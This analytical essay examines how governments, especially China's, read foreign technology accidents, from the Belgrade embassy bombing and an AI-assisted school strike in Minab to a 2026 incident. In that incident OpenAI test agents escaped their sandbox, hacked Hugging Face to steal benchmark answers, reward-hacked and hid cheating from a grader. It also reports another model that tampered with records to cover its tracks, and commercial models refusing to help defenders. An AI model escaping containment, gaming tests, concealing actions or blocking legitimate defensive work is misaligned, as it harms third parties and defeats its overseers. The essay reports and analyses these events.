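In August the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence agency that Chen Yixin heads, published its own interpretation. Global Times (2024) reported that the ministry credited China's escape largely to domestic operating systems and said the outage had exposed the United States as a "hacker empire". The ministry accepted that an update error had caused the outage, and recalled a 2007 case in which a faulty update from another American company, Symantec, crashed Windows computers. But it also raised American surveillance and 45 million cyberattacks that it blamed on hackers backed by Washington. The ministry thus treated the outage as a rival's mistake, but used it to support a much older accusation of hostility.

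The ministry's explanation of why China escaped the outage was weak. Windows still dominated the Chinese PC market, according to an analysis by the research firm Canalys cited by NBC Chicago. Most Chinese companies avoided the crash because they used a different security program, whatever operating system they ran. A faulty update from a Chinese security company could still have crashed their computers.

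State media mostly drew the same lesson as the ministry. Hu and Lin (2024), in *'Blue Screen' Raises Alarm About IT Loophole*, called the outage "entirely preventable" and blamed CrowdStrike's testing. Shao (2024), in *Global tech outage raises information security alert*, reported experts' view that the outage showed the need for technological independence. QAX, itself a domestic supplier, urged Chinese organisations to "prioritise domestic suppliers".

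The outage gave these writers a new argument for promoting domestic security products, which China had been doing since 2018, by QAX's account. In January 2026 Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including CrowdStrike. But the sources quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (2026) said the authorities were worried about confidential data leaving the country. They did not mention the outage, so it would be a mistake to treat the ban as a response to it.

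Some Americans also connected the outage with China, although China had nothing to do with the fault. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Senator Eric Schmitt asked the Pentagon whether the update had affected its systems, and that his office said he saw the outage as a warning about America's vulnerability to hostile forces, particularly China.

### A maker, a version and a repair

In both cases officials could say exactly what had failed. The affected planes were Boeing 737 MAXs with the original MCAS, and the affected computers were Windows machines running Falcon that had received one particular update. Governments could ground the MAX while other airliners kept flying, and technicians could delete the update. Nobody had to decide whether automatic flight controls or automatic updates were too dangerous to use.

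This suggests that when an AI product malfunctions, and its maker and version are known and the fault can be repaired, foreign officials can ban or replace the product without doubting AI as a whole. A rival government has extra reasons to do so, because it can embarrass the maker's country and help its own industry.

Chinese officials attributed the fault to an American product in both cases, whether or not China depended on it. China flew more MAX aircraft than almost any other country and lost citizens in one of the crashes, while CrowdStrike's fault barely affected it. Greater exposure made Chinese officials act faster and ask better technical questions. Because an American product really was to blame each time, the two cases can't show whether these officials would recognise a fault that their own products shared.

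Nor was either accident easy to mistake for an attack. Suspicion of intent would be much stronger after a military error that killed foreigners.

### When regulators looked past the product

The MAX crashes did lead some officials to question how aircraft are certified, as well as the MAX itself. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the rules, and a draft FAA review of MCAS in February 2019 found no breach. The House committee's staff thought this made matters worse, because if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the certification system was "fundamentally flawed".

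Regulators from other countries joined a review of how the FAA had certified the MAX's automated controls, according to AirlineRatings' *Major regulators join international panel reviewing the 737 MAX*. The CAAC sent experts despite the trade war. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. The law applies to future designs as well as the MAX.

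There was also a sign that at least one Chinese official saw the crashes as a warning about China's own aircraft. Two months after the grounding, the CAAC held its annual safety meeting on aircraft made in China. The Air Current found that the English summary covered only production and development. In the Chinese version, Li Jian said that recent accidents abroad "warn us to pay more attention" to the safety of domestic aircraft. His remark, made to the industry he regulates, is consistent with seeing the danger as shared. Foreign analysts who read only the English summary would have missed the remark.

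The contrary evidence from the CrowdStrike outage is weaker. The day after the outage, Global Times' *Microsoft's 'blue screen of death' incident reveals a harsh reality* (2024) described cyber risks as global and called for dialogue between governments, including China and the United States. Three days later, Global Times' *CrowdStrike outage calls for reflection on who is real threat* (2024) focused on CrowdStrike's accusations against China, although it also warned companies not to rely on a single security provider. Like Mao Ning's remarks about common challenges, such statements required no action. A rule requiring Chinese security companies to release updates in stages would have been better evidence.

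So officials may first blame a product and later examine the system that approved it. They are more likely to do this when many people have died, investigators have published the cause, and regulators already know each other. All three conditions held in aviation, and possibly none would hold for AI. Even in aviation, the reforms changed testing and disclosure, and manufacturers kept building automated aircraft.

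### AI faults that would be harder to blame on one product

An AI malfunction would break the pattern most clearly if other developers' models had the same fault. Companies train their models with similar methods on overlapping data, so replacing one model with another might not help.

Suppose a hospital's AI dosing system makes a dangerous error in 2% of unusual cases, and the hospital buys a second system from another company, with the same error rate, to check it. If the errors are independent, both systems fail in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of those cases. If half of each system's errors instead come from a training flaw they share, both fail in about 1% of those cases, 25 times as often. A Chinese hospital that replaced an American system with a Chinese one would gain little if both systems had the same flaw.

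A fault in a trained model may also lack a dependable repair. CrowdStrike's engineers could find the extra field and add a check for it. A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical values, and usually no single value causes the fault. Developers can retrain the model until the error stops appearing in tests, but it may return in a situation they didn't test. A regulator that required proof of safety first, as China did for the 737 MAX in March 2019, might never be able to allow the system back into use.

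The faulty version can also be hard to identify. If companies in both countries have adapted the same open-weight model, they may sell products with the same fault under dozens of names. Banning the foreign brand would then leave the fault in domestic products. The government's own engineers would have to discover this and then convince ministers who had just told the public to buy domestic.

If an AI accident had all these features, officials would find it much harder to treat the accident as a rival's lapse. But a government could still stop short of a halt by taking the systems out of its hospitals, as China took the MAX out of service, while its companies kept training new models in the hope of finding one without the fault.

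## When a rival doubts that it was an accident: Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026

Nobody suspected Boeing of wanting its aircraft to crash, but a government that bombs the wrong building has more trouble showing that the strike was an accident, because bombs are meant to destroy buildings. Two examples are the American strikes on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026. AI played no part in Belgrade, but the case shows in detail how China judged the American claim that the bombing was a mistake.

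### How the CIA picked the embassy

In the spring of 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. China opposed the campaign, which the UN Security Council had not authorised. After several weeks the planners were running short of targets, and the CIA proposed the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that traded in military equipment. It was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign, according to Dumbaugh's *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (2000).

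The CIA had the agency's street address, but the bombs needed coordinates. In *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who later explained the error in Beijing, described how an intelligence officer worked them out. The officer took the addresses of three known buildings about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to the agency's street, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers there ran in the same sequence. The officer marked the Chinese embassy instead, about 300 metres from the agency.

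American databases should have exposed the mistake, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Reviewers in Europe then checked the target's coordinates against a database entry that repeated the same coordinates. CIA director George Tenet (1999) called this check circular in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*.

One intelligence officer, who remembered that the agency was a block away, did have doubts and phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. On the afternoon of 7 May the officer learned that the building was on that night's list and phoned again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The task force had not understood that the building might be the wrong one altogether, and nobody, including the officer, suspected that it was an embassy.

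Around midnight a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and wounded at least 20 other people.

### Apologies, money and a dismissal

NATO said within hours that it had struck the wrong building, but China reached a different conclusion just as fast. About ten hours after the bombing, China's ambassador read a statement at a Security Council meeting that Beijing had requested, saying that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the Chinese embassy, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999).

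Several American officials apologised on 8 May, and President Bill Clinton did so publicly on 10 May. Dumbaugh reports that the Chinese government did not publicise any of these apologies until 11 May. By then, crowds had stoned the American embassy in Beijing and set fire to the consul-general's residence in Chengdu. A student leader from Guangzhou told the BBC in *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy* that protesters there did not know NATO had apologised. President Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's calls for a week, although the two governments had agreed on a hotline in 1997, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sends 'message to Nato' with Xi's visit*. The AI incident line that American officials announced in 2026 would also work only if someone were willing to answer it.

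China demanded a public apology, a thorough investigation, its detailed results and severe punishment for those responsible, and eventually received some version of each. In June, Pickering took officials from the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence agencies to Beijing, where they showed maps and satellite photographs. He admitted that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". The United States paid $4.5 million to the wounded and the families of the dead, calling the payment voluntary to avoid accepting legal liability. It also agreed to pay $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that protesters had done to American missions.

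In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded six managers and commended the officer who had raised doubts. Dejevsky (2000) reported in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* that the agency withheld the names and released the news on a Saturday night. A lawyer for one of those disciplined said the CIA had produced scapegoats to satisfy political pressure.

### Why China rejected the explanation

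The Chinese foreign ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists the objections Pickering heard. Chinese officials thought the Americans must have known where the embassy was, and found it illogical that they would aim a precision bomb with a method meant for soldiers in the field. They also said that American databases were updated often, and that it was inconceivable that every review had missed the error. After the CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded others, the ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) repeated this last objection, calling so many simultaneous lapses "hard for people to believe".

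That objection is weaker than it sounds, because reviewers who rely on one outdated database will all miss the same error, even though independent reviewers rarely would. Pickering told the Chinese that the databases were not independent and that the wrong address had spread from one to another. The American account was therefore quite plausible, but to accept it, Chinese officials had to believe that the world's most advanced military had organised its checks badly.

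America's reputation for precision made the bombing harder to accept as an accident. The bombs hit exactly where the crew aimed them, and few people outside the American government knew how crudely the CIA had chosen the spot. Advanced AI could create the same difficulty, because the more capable a government says its systems are, the less willing a rival will be to believe that one made a stupid mistake.

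The CIA's role also looked suspicious. The only target the agency picked in the whole campaign was the embassy of a government that opposed the war. This fits a deliberate attack, but it also fits an accident, because an agency that rarely chose bombing targets had no procedures for doing so, as Tenet admitted. Jervis warned that people take evidence of this kind as proof of the theory they already hold.

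Pickering argued that the United States had no motive, because it wanted better relations with China and needed Beijing's help at the Security Council to end the war. This is a good argument that Clinton did not order the attack, but it does not answer the suspicion among some Chinese that a few officials had planned it to wreck the relationship. Pickering replied that the errors had occurred in separate places and that some dated from 1997, before anyone could have planned the attack.

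Chinese leaders also had domestic reasons for their position. The tenth anniversary of the killings around Tiananmen Square was a month away, and anger at Washington was safer for them than anger at the Communist Party. But the BBC's interviews suggest that much of the public anger was real. David Rank, then a diplomat at the American embassy, heard it from liberal Chinese friends.

China blamed the United States far more than NATO's other members. Holland (1999) reported in *Peking rejects explanation for embassy bomb* that the Chinese had largely forgiven the other allies by mid-June. Chinese officials held friendly trade talks with a British minister on the same day they dismissed Pickering's account. The uneven blame was partly fair, since Americans had chosen the target and flown the bomber. It also suited a government that saw Washington, much more than London, as its rival.

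### What others found later

In October 1999 Britain's *Observer* and Denmark's *Politiken* reported that the bombing was deliberate. Citing unnamed NATO sources, they said the embassy had been transmitting messages for Yugoslav forces, and that NATO had therefore removed it from the list of protected buildings. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called the story "balderdash". Twenty years later, reporters from both papers told the BBC that they stood by it.

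Steven Lee Myers of the *New York Times* investigated the bombing for months, interviewing thirty people and reading leaked documents. He found more mistakes than officials had acknowledged but no evidence of intent. Myers told the Columbia Journalism Review (*NATO bombed a Chinese embassy*, 2024) that no other journalist had since been able to match the *Observer*'s claims. Amnesty International, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade*, concluded that the basic information needed to prevent the mistake was publicly available. American officials also said they learned after the bombing that the embassy was China's main centre for collecting intelligence in Europe, which would have given someone a motive but does not show that anyone acted on it.

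The evidence still best supports an accident, but it has had little effect on Chinese opinion. When the academic James Wertsch discussed the bombing with students in 2014, the Chinese students all knew about it and considered it deliberate, while the Americans knew almost nothing about it. Observers quoted in the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call* said the strike spurred China's military modernisation.

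### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. That morning, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

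President Donald Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that American military investigators had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have led it to fire a Tomahawk missile at the school by mistake. Unnamed sources in a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, said the American military had believed the site was an Iranian naval base.

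Later reports described failures much like those in Belgrade. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the officials' software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts that officials also missed a note that the site was a school. The correct information existed before both bombings, in the phone book and one persistent officer's memory in 1999, and in the military's own records in 2026.

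The AI's part is less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify targets and help choose weapons for them. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an internal Pentagon review blamed reliance on the system, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff working to prevent civilian harm. But in March, the sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people.

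These accounts could all be true. If Maven's records still listed the building as a naval facility, its recommendation followed from the data, and people were wrong to trust it without checking. That would still be an accident involving AI, even though engineers would find no malfunction in the software.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. Investigators submitted findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign, but the Pentagon had released none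 of them by 26 November.

The speed of a bombing campaign could raise a rival's suspicions even if the software worked as designed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. In 1999 NATO hit more than 900 sites in 78 days. If planners misidentified one target in a thousand, they would make about one such error in the whole Yugoslav campaign, but one on the first day in Iran and thirteen in the first month. A foreign government that sees several wrong buildings destroyed in a few weeks may suspect a deliberate policy, even if the error rate has not changed since 1999.

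### A crime, a lapse and a warning

Iranian media could use evidence of American error to condemn the strike on the school, without having to prove that it was deliberate. In September, the state broadcaster PressTV published *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026), which blamed AI-driven targeting, outdated intelligence and weak human oversight for attacks on schools and hospitals. Later that month it reported, in *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), that American officials had known within hours that their own military was responsible. To a country already under attack, the strike was part of a hostile campaign even if no one had aimed at children.

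The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. An attacker can commit that crime without meaning to hit a school, so proving that the strike was a mistake would not necessarily be a defence. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, so its findings are hard to dismiss as Iranian propaganda.

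Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the strike mainly as a failure of one country's military, which had not taken all feasible precautions and needed reform. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer said instead that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is close to the shared-danger reading, but it comes from someone who builds such weapons, not from a government.

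A Chinese or Russian commander could draw the same lesson, since any army's targeting software is less reliable when its records are old. One of Chen Yixin's six risks concerned algorithms that affect the accuracy of strikes, but it is unclear whether he had Minab in mind. A new rule requiring Chinese officers to recheck old intelligence before acting on an AI system's recommendation would be better evidence that China had drawn the lesson, but an army would probably keep such a rule secret.

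Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. This may well help, since software that compares a target with public maps could have flagged both the school and the embassy. But it also means that the US military increased its use of AI after a disaster that involved it.

### Human control at the November summit

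Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, though China wrote in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

There is no clear evidence that Minab prompted any of this. The idea dates back at least to November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

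The Minab strike may also have complied with the rule that Bessent described. The retired American general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and Amodei described the same arrangement. If they are right, the missile hit a school despite human approval. A useful agreement would have to specify what the human must check, how old the intelligence may be and how much time the human must have. Human approval also makes an accident harder to prove, because a suspicious government can say that the person who approved the strike knew what was there.

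### What would make an accident claim believable

A rival has reason to believe that an attack was accidental when the other government does something it would be unlikely to do after a deliberate one. Most of the usual steps, in their weakest form, are ones a government might well take after a deliberate attack too.

| Step | Why a guilty government might take it too | A more convincing version |
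|---|---|---|
| Prompt admission | Denial is pointless once others can identify the weapon | Admitting responsibility before anyone else can prove it |
| Evidence | The government chooses what to show | Original records, with proof that nobody altered them |
| Punishment | It can sacrifice junior staff | Public charges against named people, including senior ones |
| Harm to itself | It may have misjudged how others would react | The same fault also hits its own forces or citizens |

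In Belgrade the Americans admitted responsibility quickly, but their changing explanations gave the Chinese something to attack. Tenet said that satellite images had shown no flags or other markings on the building, though the embassy had a large red flag and a bronze plaque visible from the street. The images may not have shown them, but Tenet's remark made Jens Holsøe of *Politiken* suspicious enough to start investigating. After Minab, Trump's suggestion that Iran might be responsible did more damage. When a government first denies firing a missile and later calls it a mistake, others have less reason to believe the second account because they know the first was false.

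Deciding whom to punish is especially hard when AI is involved. If an officer approves hundreds of targets in a day because commanders expect that pace, punishing the officer looks like scapegoating, but punishing nobody looks like a cover-up. Punishing the commanders and the officials who cut the review staff would be more convincing, but governments are reluctant to charge them.

Harm to the country that made the mistake is the most persuasive evidence of an accident, but no government can arrange it afterwards. Washington suffered diplomatically from the Belgrade bombing, as Pickering argued, but that harm came from China's reaction. The case for an accident would have been much stronger if the same outdated database had also led American forces to bomb an ally's embassy. After an AI accident, a government might be able to show that the same model had earlier made similar errors in the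 country's own hospitals or on its training ranges.

Keeping records is the step that governments can most easily prepare in advance. The Chinese could look at Pickering's charts in 1999, but they had to trust that he had not left anything out. AI systems can log what they recommended, which data they used and who approved the result. A military could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral country. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but investigators who later opened the logs could use it to check whether anyone had changed them. The logs would not reveal an order given by telephone, and few militaries would willingly show a rival how they choose targets.

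Militaries may not be keeping any suitable records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had been involved in a different strike that killed a civilian. A government that cannot tell whether AI was involved has little chance of proving to a rival that an AI system was at fault.

Meeting these conditions may still not change a rival's mind. China continued to reject the American explanation of the Belgrade bombing, but the two governments agreed on compensation within eight months.

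## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, as read in China

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts AI models. No person chose the target, whereas after the Belgrade and Minab strikes foreign governments had to judge what American officers had meant to hit. The agents hurt nobody and reached only limited data, but the intrusion is the nearest real case so far to a misalignment disaster. Chinese state media, scholars and a security ministry all commented on it.

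### Five days with no known culprit

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never planned to release. From 8 July, agents running on these models found ways out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems to get them.

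On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish. The company had reported it to the police but did not know which model was responsible. It thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model, or used an open-weight model that had none.

Hugging Face also said that its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the record of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on Hugging Face's own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Fortune (2026) noted on 20 July that this detail was getting even more attention than the attack. The story of a Chinese model helping an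 American company was therefore popular in the United States before anyone knew that American models had done the damage.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

For five days, the intrusion looked like misuse. Hugging Face had written about an "attacker", and most readers would have imagined a criminal gang or a state. OpenAI's admission showed that it was a loss of control. Nothing on Hugging Face's computers could have shown this as clearly, because the evidence of who had ordered the intrusion, or that nobody had, was at OpenAI.

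### Misaligned, badly contained, or both

In its August technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended", a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and had switched off safeguards that normally prevent this, to see the models' full ability. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not intended them to target a real company or to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks.

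The technical report describes the behaviour as misaligned, and there is good evidence for that label. The agents were reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing it as the developer intended. OpenAI found that training had encouraged this. In one earlier exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead, and the training process rewarded the copy. Such cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the prototype, and some agents tried to hide it from the automated grader.

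The test gave the agents more incentive to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

The event was also a containment accident. In May, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

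Both labels are correct. Misalignment explains why the agents tried to get out, and poor containment explains why they succeeded. A better-sealed environment would have left OpenAI with a cheating model but no victim, while a model that accepted failure would have stayed inside even a leaky one. (The models were still under test, so this was not an accident with a deployed system like the dosing software or the 737 MAX.)

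A foreign government can find support here for reading the intrusion either as a rival's lapse or as a sign of a shared danger. OpenAI missed its own alarms, which supports the first reading. So does a later experiment in which the models became over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. But OpenAI also wrote that reward hacking is present in "all current frontier LLMs" (large language models). If so, the danger extends beyond OpenAI's models, although a company in trouble has an obvious motive to say this.

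### A ministry warns the public

Neither China's Foreign Ministry nor its internet regulator appears to have commented publicly on the intrusion. A Global Times article about it includes remarks by a spokesperson, but the spokesperson was responding to an American accusation about Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The Ministry of State Security gave the fullest official response in an article on its WeChat account. *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (李, 2026), whose title warns of AI that acts on its own initiative, reproduced the article on 5 August. The ministry described the intrusion as by no means an isolated technical accident. It warned, without limiting the point to American models, that an AI able to work round any rule to finish its task could do unthinkable damage in government, finance or energy.

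The ministry then criticised closed models, which customers can use but not inspect. It called them black boxes that give no warning before they misbehave, cannot be stopped while they do it, and leave no way to trace what happened. This is a weak explanation of the July intrusion, because OpenAI had full access to the models, their logs and their written reasoning, and still took about a week to discover the break-in. Publishing the models would not have made their billions of parameters any easier to interpret. Hugging Face benefited from GLM-5.2 because it could run the model privately and without a supplier's restrictions.

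The article also wrongly reports that the party running the test had to turn to a Chinese model, which makes it sound as though OpenAI itself had needed China's help.

The ministry advised ordinary users and office workers to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, give AI programs as few permissions as possible, and keep state secrets away from them. None of this would stop agents from escaping a laboratory, and the ministry asked nothing of Chinese developers. The article therefore reads as a warning about a shared danger, followed by the kind of advice a government gives about a rival's products. The ministry may not have been very concerned about loss of control, since its head, Chen Yixin, left it off his list of six AI risks in September.

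The Foreign Ministry came closest to the subject in mid-September, when a journalist asked its spokesperson Guo Jiakun about a call by Elon Musk and others for AI companies to slow down. The call had also described a Chinese advantage in AI as a possible threat to American security. Guo replied that "threat narratives" and malicious competition only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) from Russia's Sputnik news agency (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

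He was more forthcoming the next day. *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), quotes him as saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. He added that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. So the ministry was willing to discuss loss of control as a shared problem, but objected when Americans combined a call to slow down with a warning about China.

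### The rescuer in state media

State media said much more. *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) appeared in Global Times on 23 July. On the same day, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online ran *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (人民網, 2026), whose headline credits Chinese AI with helping to settle an unprecedented accident. The news agency Xinhua published *新闻分析丨美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场* (新华网, 2026), an analysis of how a Chinese model "saved the day". On 28 July, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), a commentary by a former correspondent for Chinese state television.

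| Article | Danger to everyone | Closed American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Global Times) | AI risks cross borders, so China and the United States should work together on monitoring and response | Their strict filters shut out defenders, a "structural" flaw | Proof of the value of China's open approach |
| 人民網 (People's Daily Online, Japanese edition) | A real-life *Terminator*, but no call for joint action | Overcautious safeguards refused to help the victim | Helped end the crisis; American internet users tell OpenAI to learn from it |
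| 新华网 (Xinhua) | Advanced models in general carry unknown risks | Safeguards could not tell attackers from defenders | Allowed a timely response; more evidence of China's importance in AI |
| Wei (South China Morning Post) | AI is outpacing governance, so nations must cooperate | Not inherently safer than open ones | The "unlikely rescuer", while Washington calls such models a threat |

These articles mainly criticise the refusal to help Hugging Face and give much less space to why the agents broke in. In Global Times, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute criticised America's "national security guardrails" for obstructing the people trying to respond. Chen Jing was objecting to too many restrictions, but the intrusion happened after OpenAI had removed restrictions for a test. A reader who relied only on Chen Jing's account would want more open models with fewer filters,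 which would not help keep a misaligned agent in its sandbox.

The complaint is still fair. Hugging Face made it first, and in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the British programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was harming software security. But Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Neither Global Times nor the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online reported that statement.

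The headlines also overstated what GLM-5.2 did. By Hugging Face's account, it analysed the record of the attack after other tools had detected it, while the company's staff closed the security holes and rebuilt the damaged machines. Outlets outside mainland China also exaggerated the model's role. The South China Morning Post ran Shen (2026) under the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, and Reuters wrote that the model had been used to "rein in" the agents.

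The rescue story suited Beijing because Washington was then considering restrictions on Chinese models. Much of the Global Times article is about these possible restrictions. It notes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies had asked the American government not to cut off access to them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), summarising Reuters, reports that Chinese state media increasingly present open models as the answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain".

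The state-run China Economic Net (中国经济网) also told much the same story to readers in China in *OpenAI 大模型失控，中方救场* (2026), adding figures on how quickly GLM-5.2 had gained customers. The commercial press was more mocking. 龙's *震惊硅谷！OpenAI模型“失控越狱”，入侵HuggingFace“抄答案”，智谱GLM 5.2临危救场* repeated a joke that victims of OpenAI have to use a Chinese model because Claude will not help them.

Some state newspapers covered the intrusion without appealing to national pride. Legal Daily's *OpenAI模型失控敲响网络安全警钟* (3 August 2026) mentioned that Hugging Face had switched to a tool it could run in-house, but not that the tool was Chinese. Its concern was that no country had rules for AI agents that escape and attack on their own. It said that a model from another American company had earlier broken out of a test, sent emails and tampered with records to hide what it had done. The newspaper thought the OpenAI case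 was much more serious because the agents had escaped unprompted, whereas testers had usually told models to escape in such cases.

On 29 August, after OpenAI had published its technical report, People's Daily Online also carried a more sober article, *人工智能发展应敲响安防警钟* (科技日报, 2026), reprinted from Science and Technology Daily. Its headline is a call for a safety alarm over the development of AI in general. The article drew on an independent investigation by two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 AIs that should have been isolated from one another. The change of tone may simply reflect a different newspaper and readership, but by then there was also far more evidence about the agents, and the rescue was less novel.

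### What Chinese specialists thought had gone wrong

Chinese specialists came closer to treating the danger as shared. In *OpenAI承认其模型失控 专家：AI安全治理迫在眉睫* (2026), the state broadcaster 央视新闻 asked Liu Xingliang, a digital-economy scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whether the agents' independence was an inevitable result of greater ability or a fault in their training. Liu leaned towards the first explanation, comparing the AI to a clever and determined employee who finds another way when the normal route is blocked. He recommended teaching AI which lines it must never cross rather than making it stupider.

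Whether Liu is right affects how soon China should worry. If the behaviour comes from ability, Chinese models will show it once they are as capable as OpenAI's prototype, which Chinese officials might expect to take some months. If it comes from rewards that favour cheating, less capable Chinese models may already have the flaw, provided their developers use similar methods. OpenAI's later findings support both explanations, because cheating increased during training but only a very capable agent could have carried out the break-in.

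Liu also called the joint investigation by OpenAI and Hugging Face a positive sign. According to Mercer's theory, observers explain away a rival's welcome acts, so Liu was more generous than it would predict. But Liu was praising two companies, which is easier than praising the American government.

Two other experts spoke to Science and Technology Daily. In *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”* (崔, 2026), Huang Wenhong of the CCID institute, a research body under China's industry ministry, said that the model had no will of its own, that its motive came from the task, and that its ability had outgrown the limits people had set. He recommended treating every agent as a possible insider threat, giving it few permissions and an automatic cut-off. Wang Liejun of the security company QAX said that defenders should assume their software has flaws and build systems that can survive an attack. QAX sells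 such defences, so the intrusion was good for its business, but the advice is sensible for any country.

Zhang Yue, a computer scientist at Shandong University, told Xinhua that AI was changing from a passive tool into something that makes plans and acts on the world. The main question for Zhang was whether people could understand, verify and supervise such systems. None of these statements depends on the model being American.

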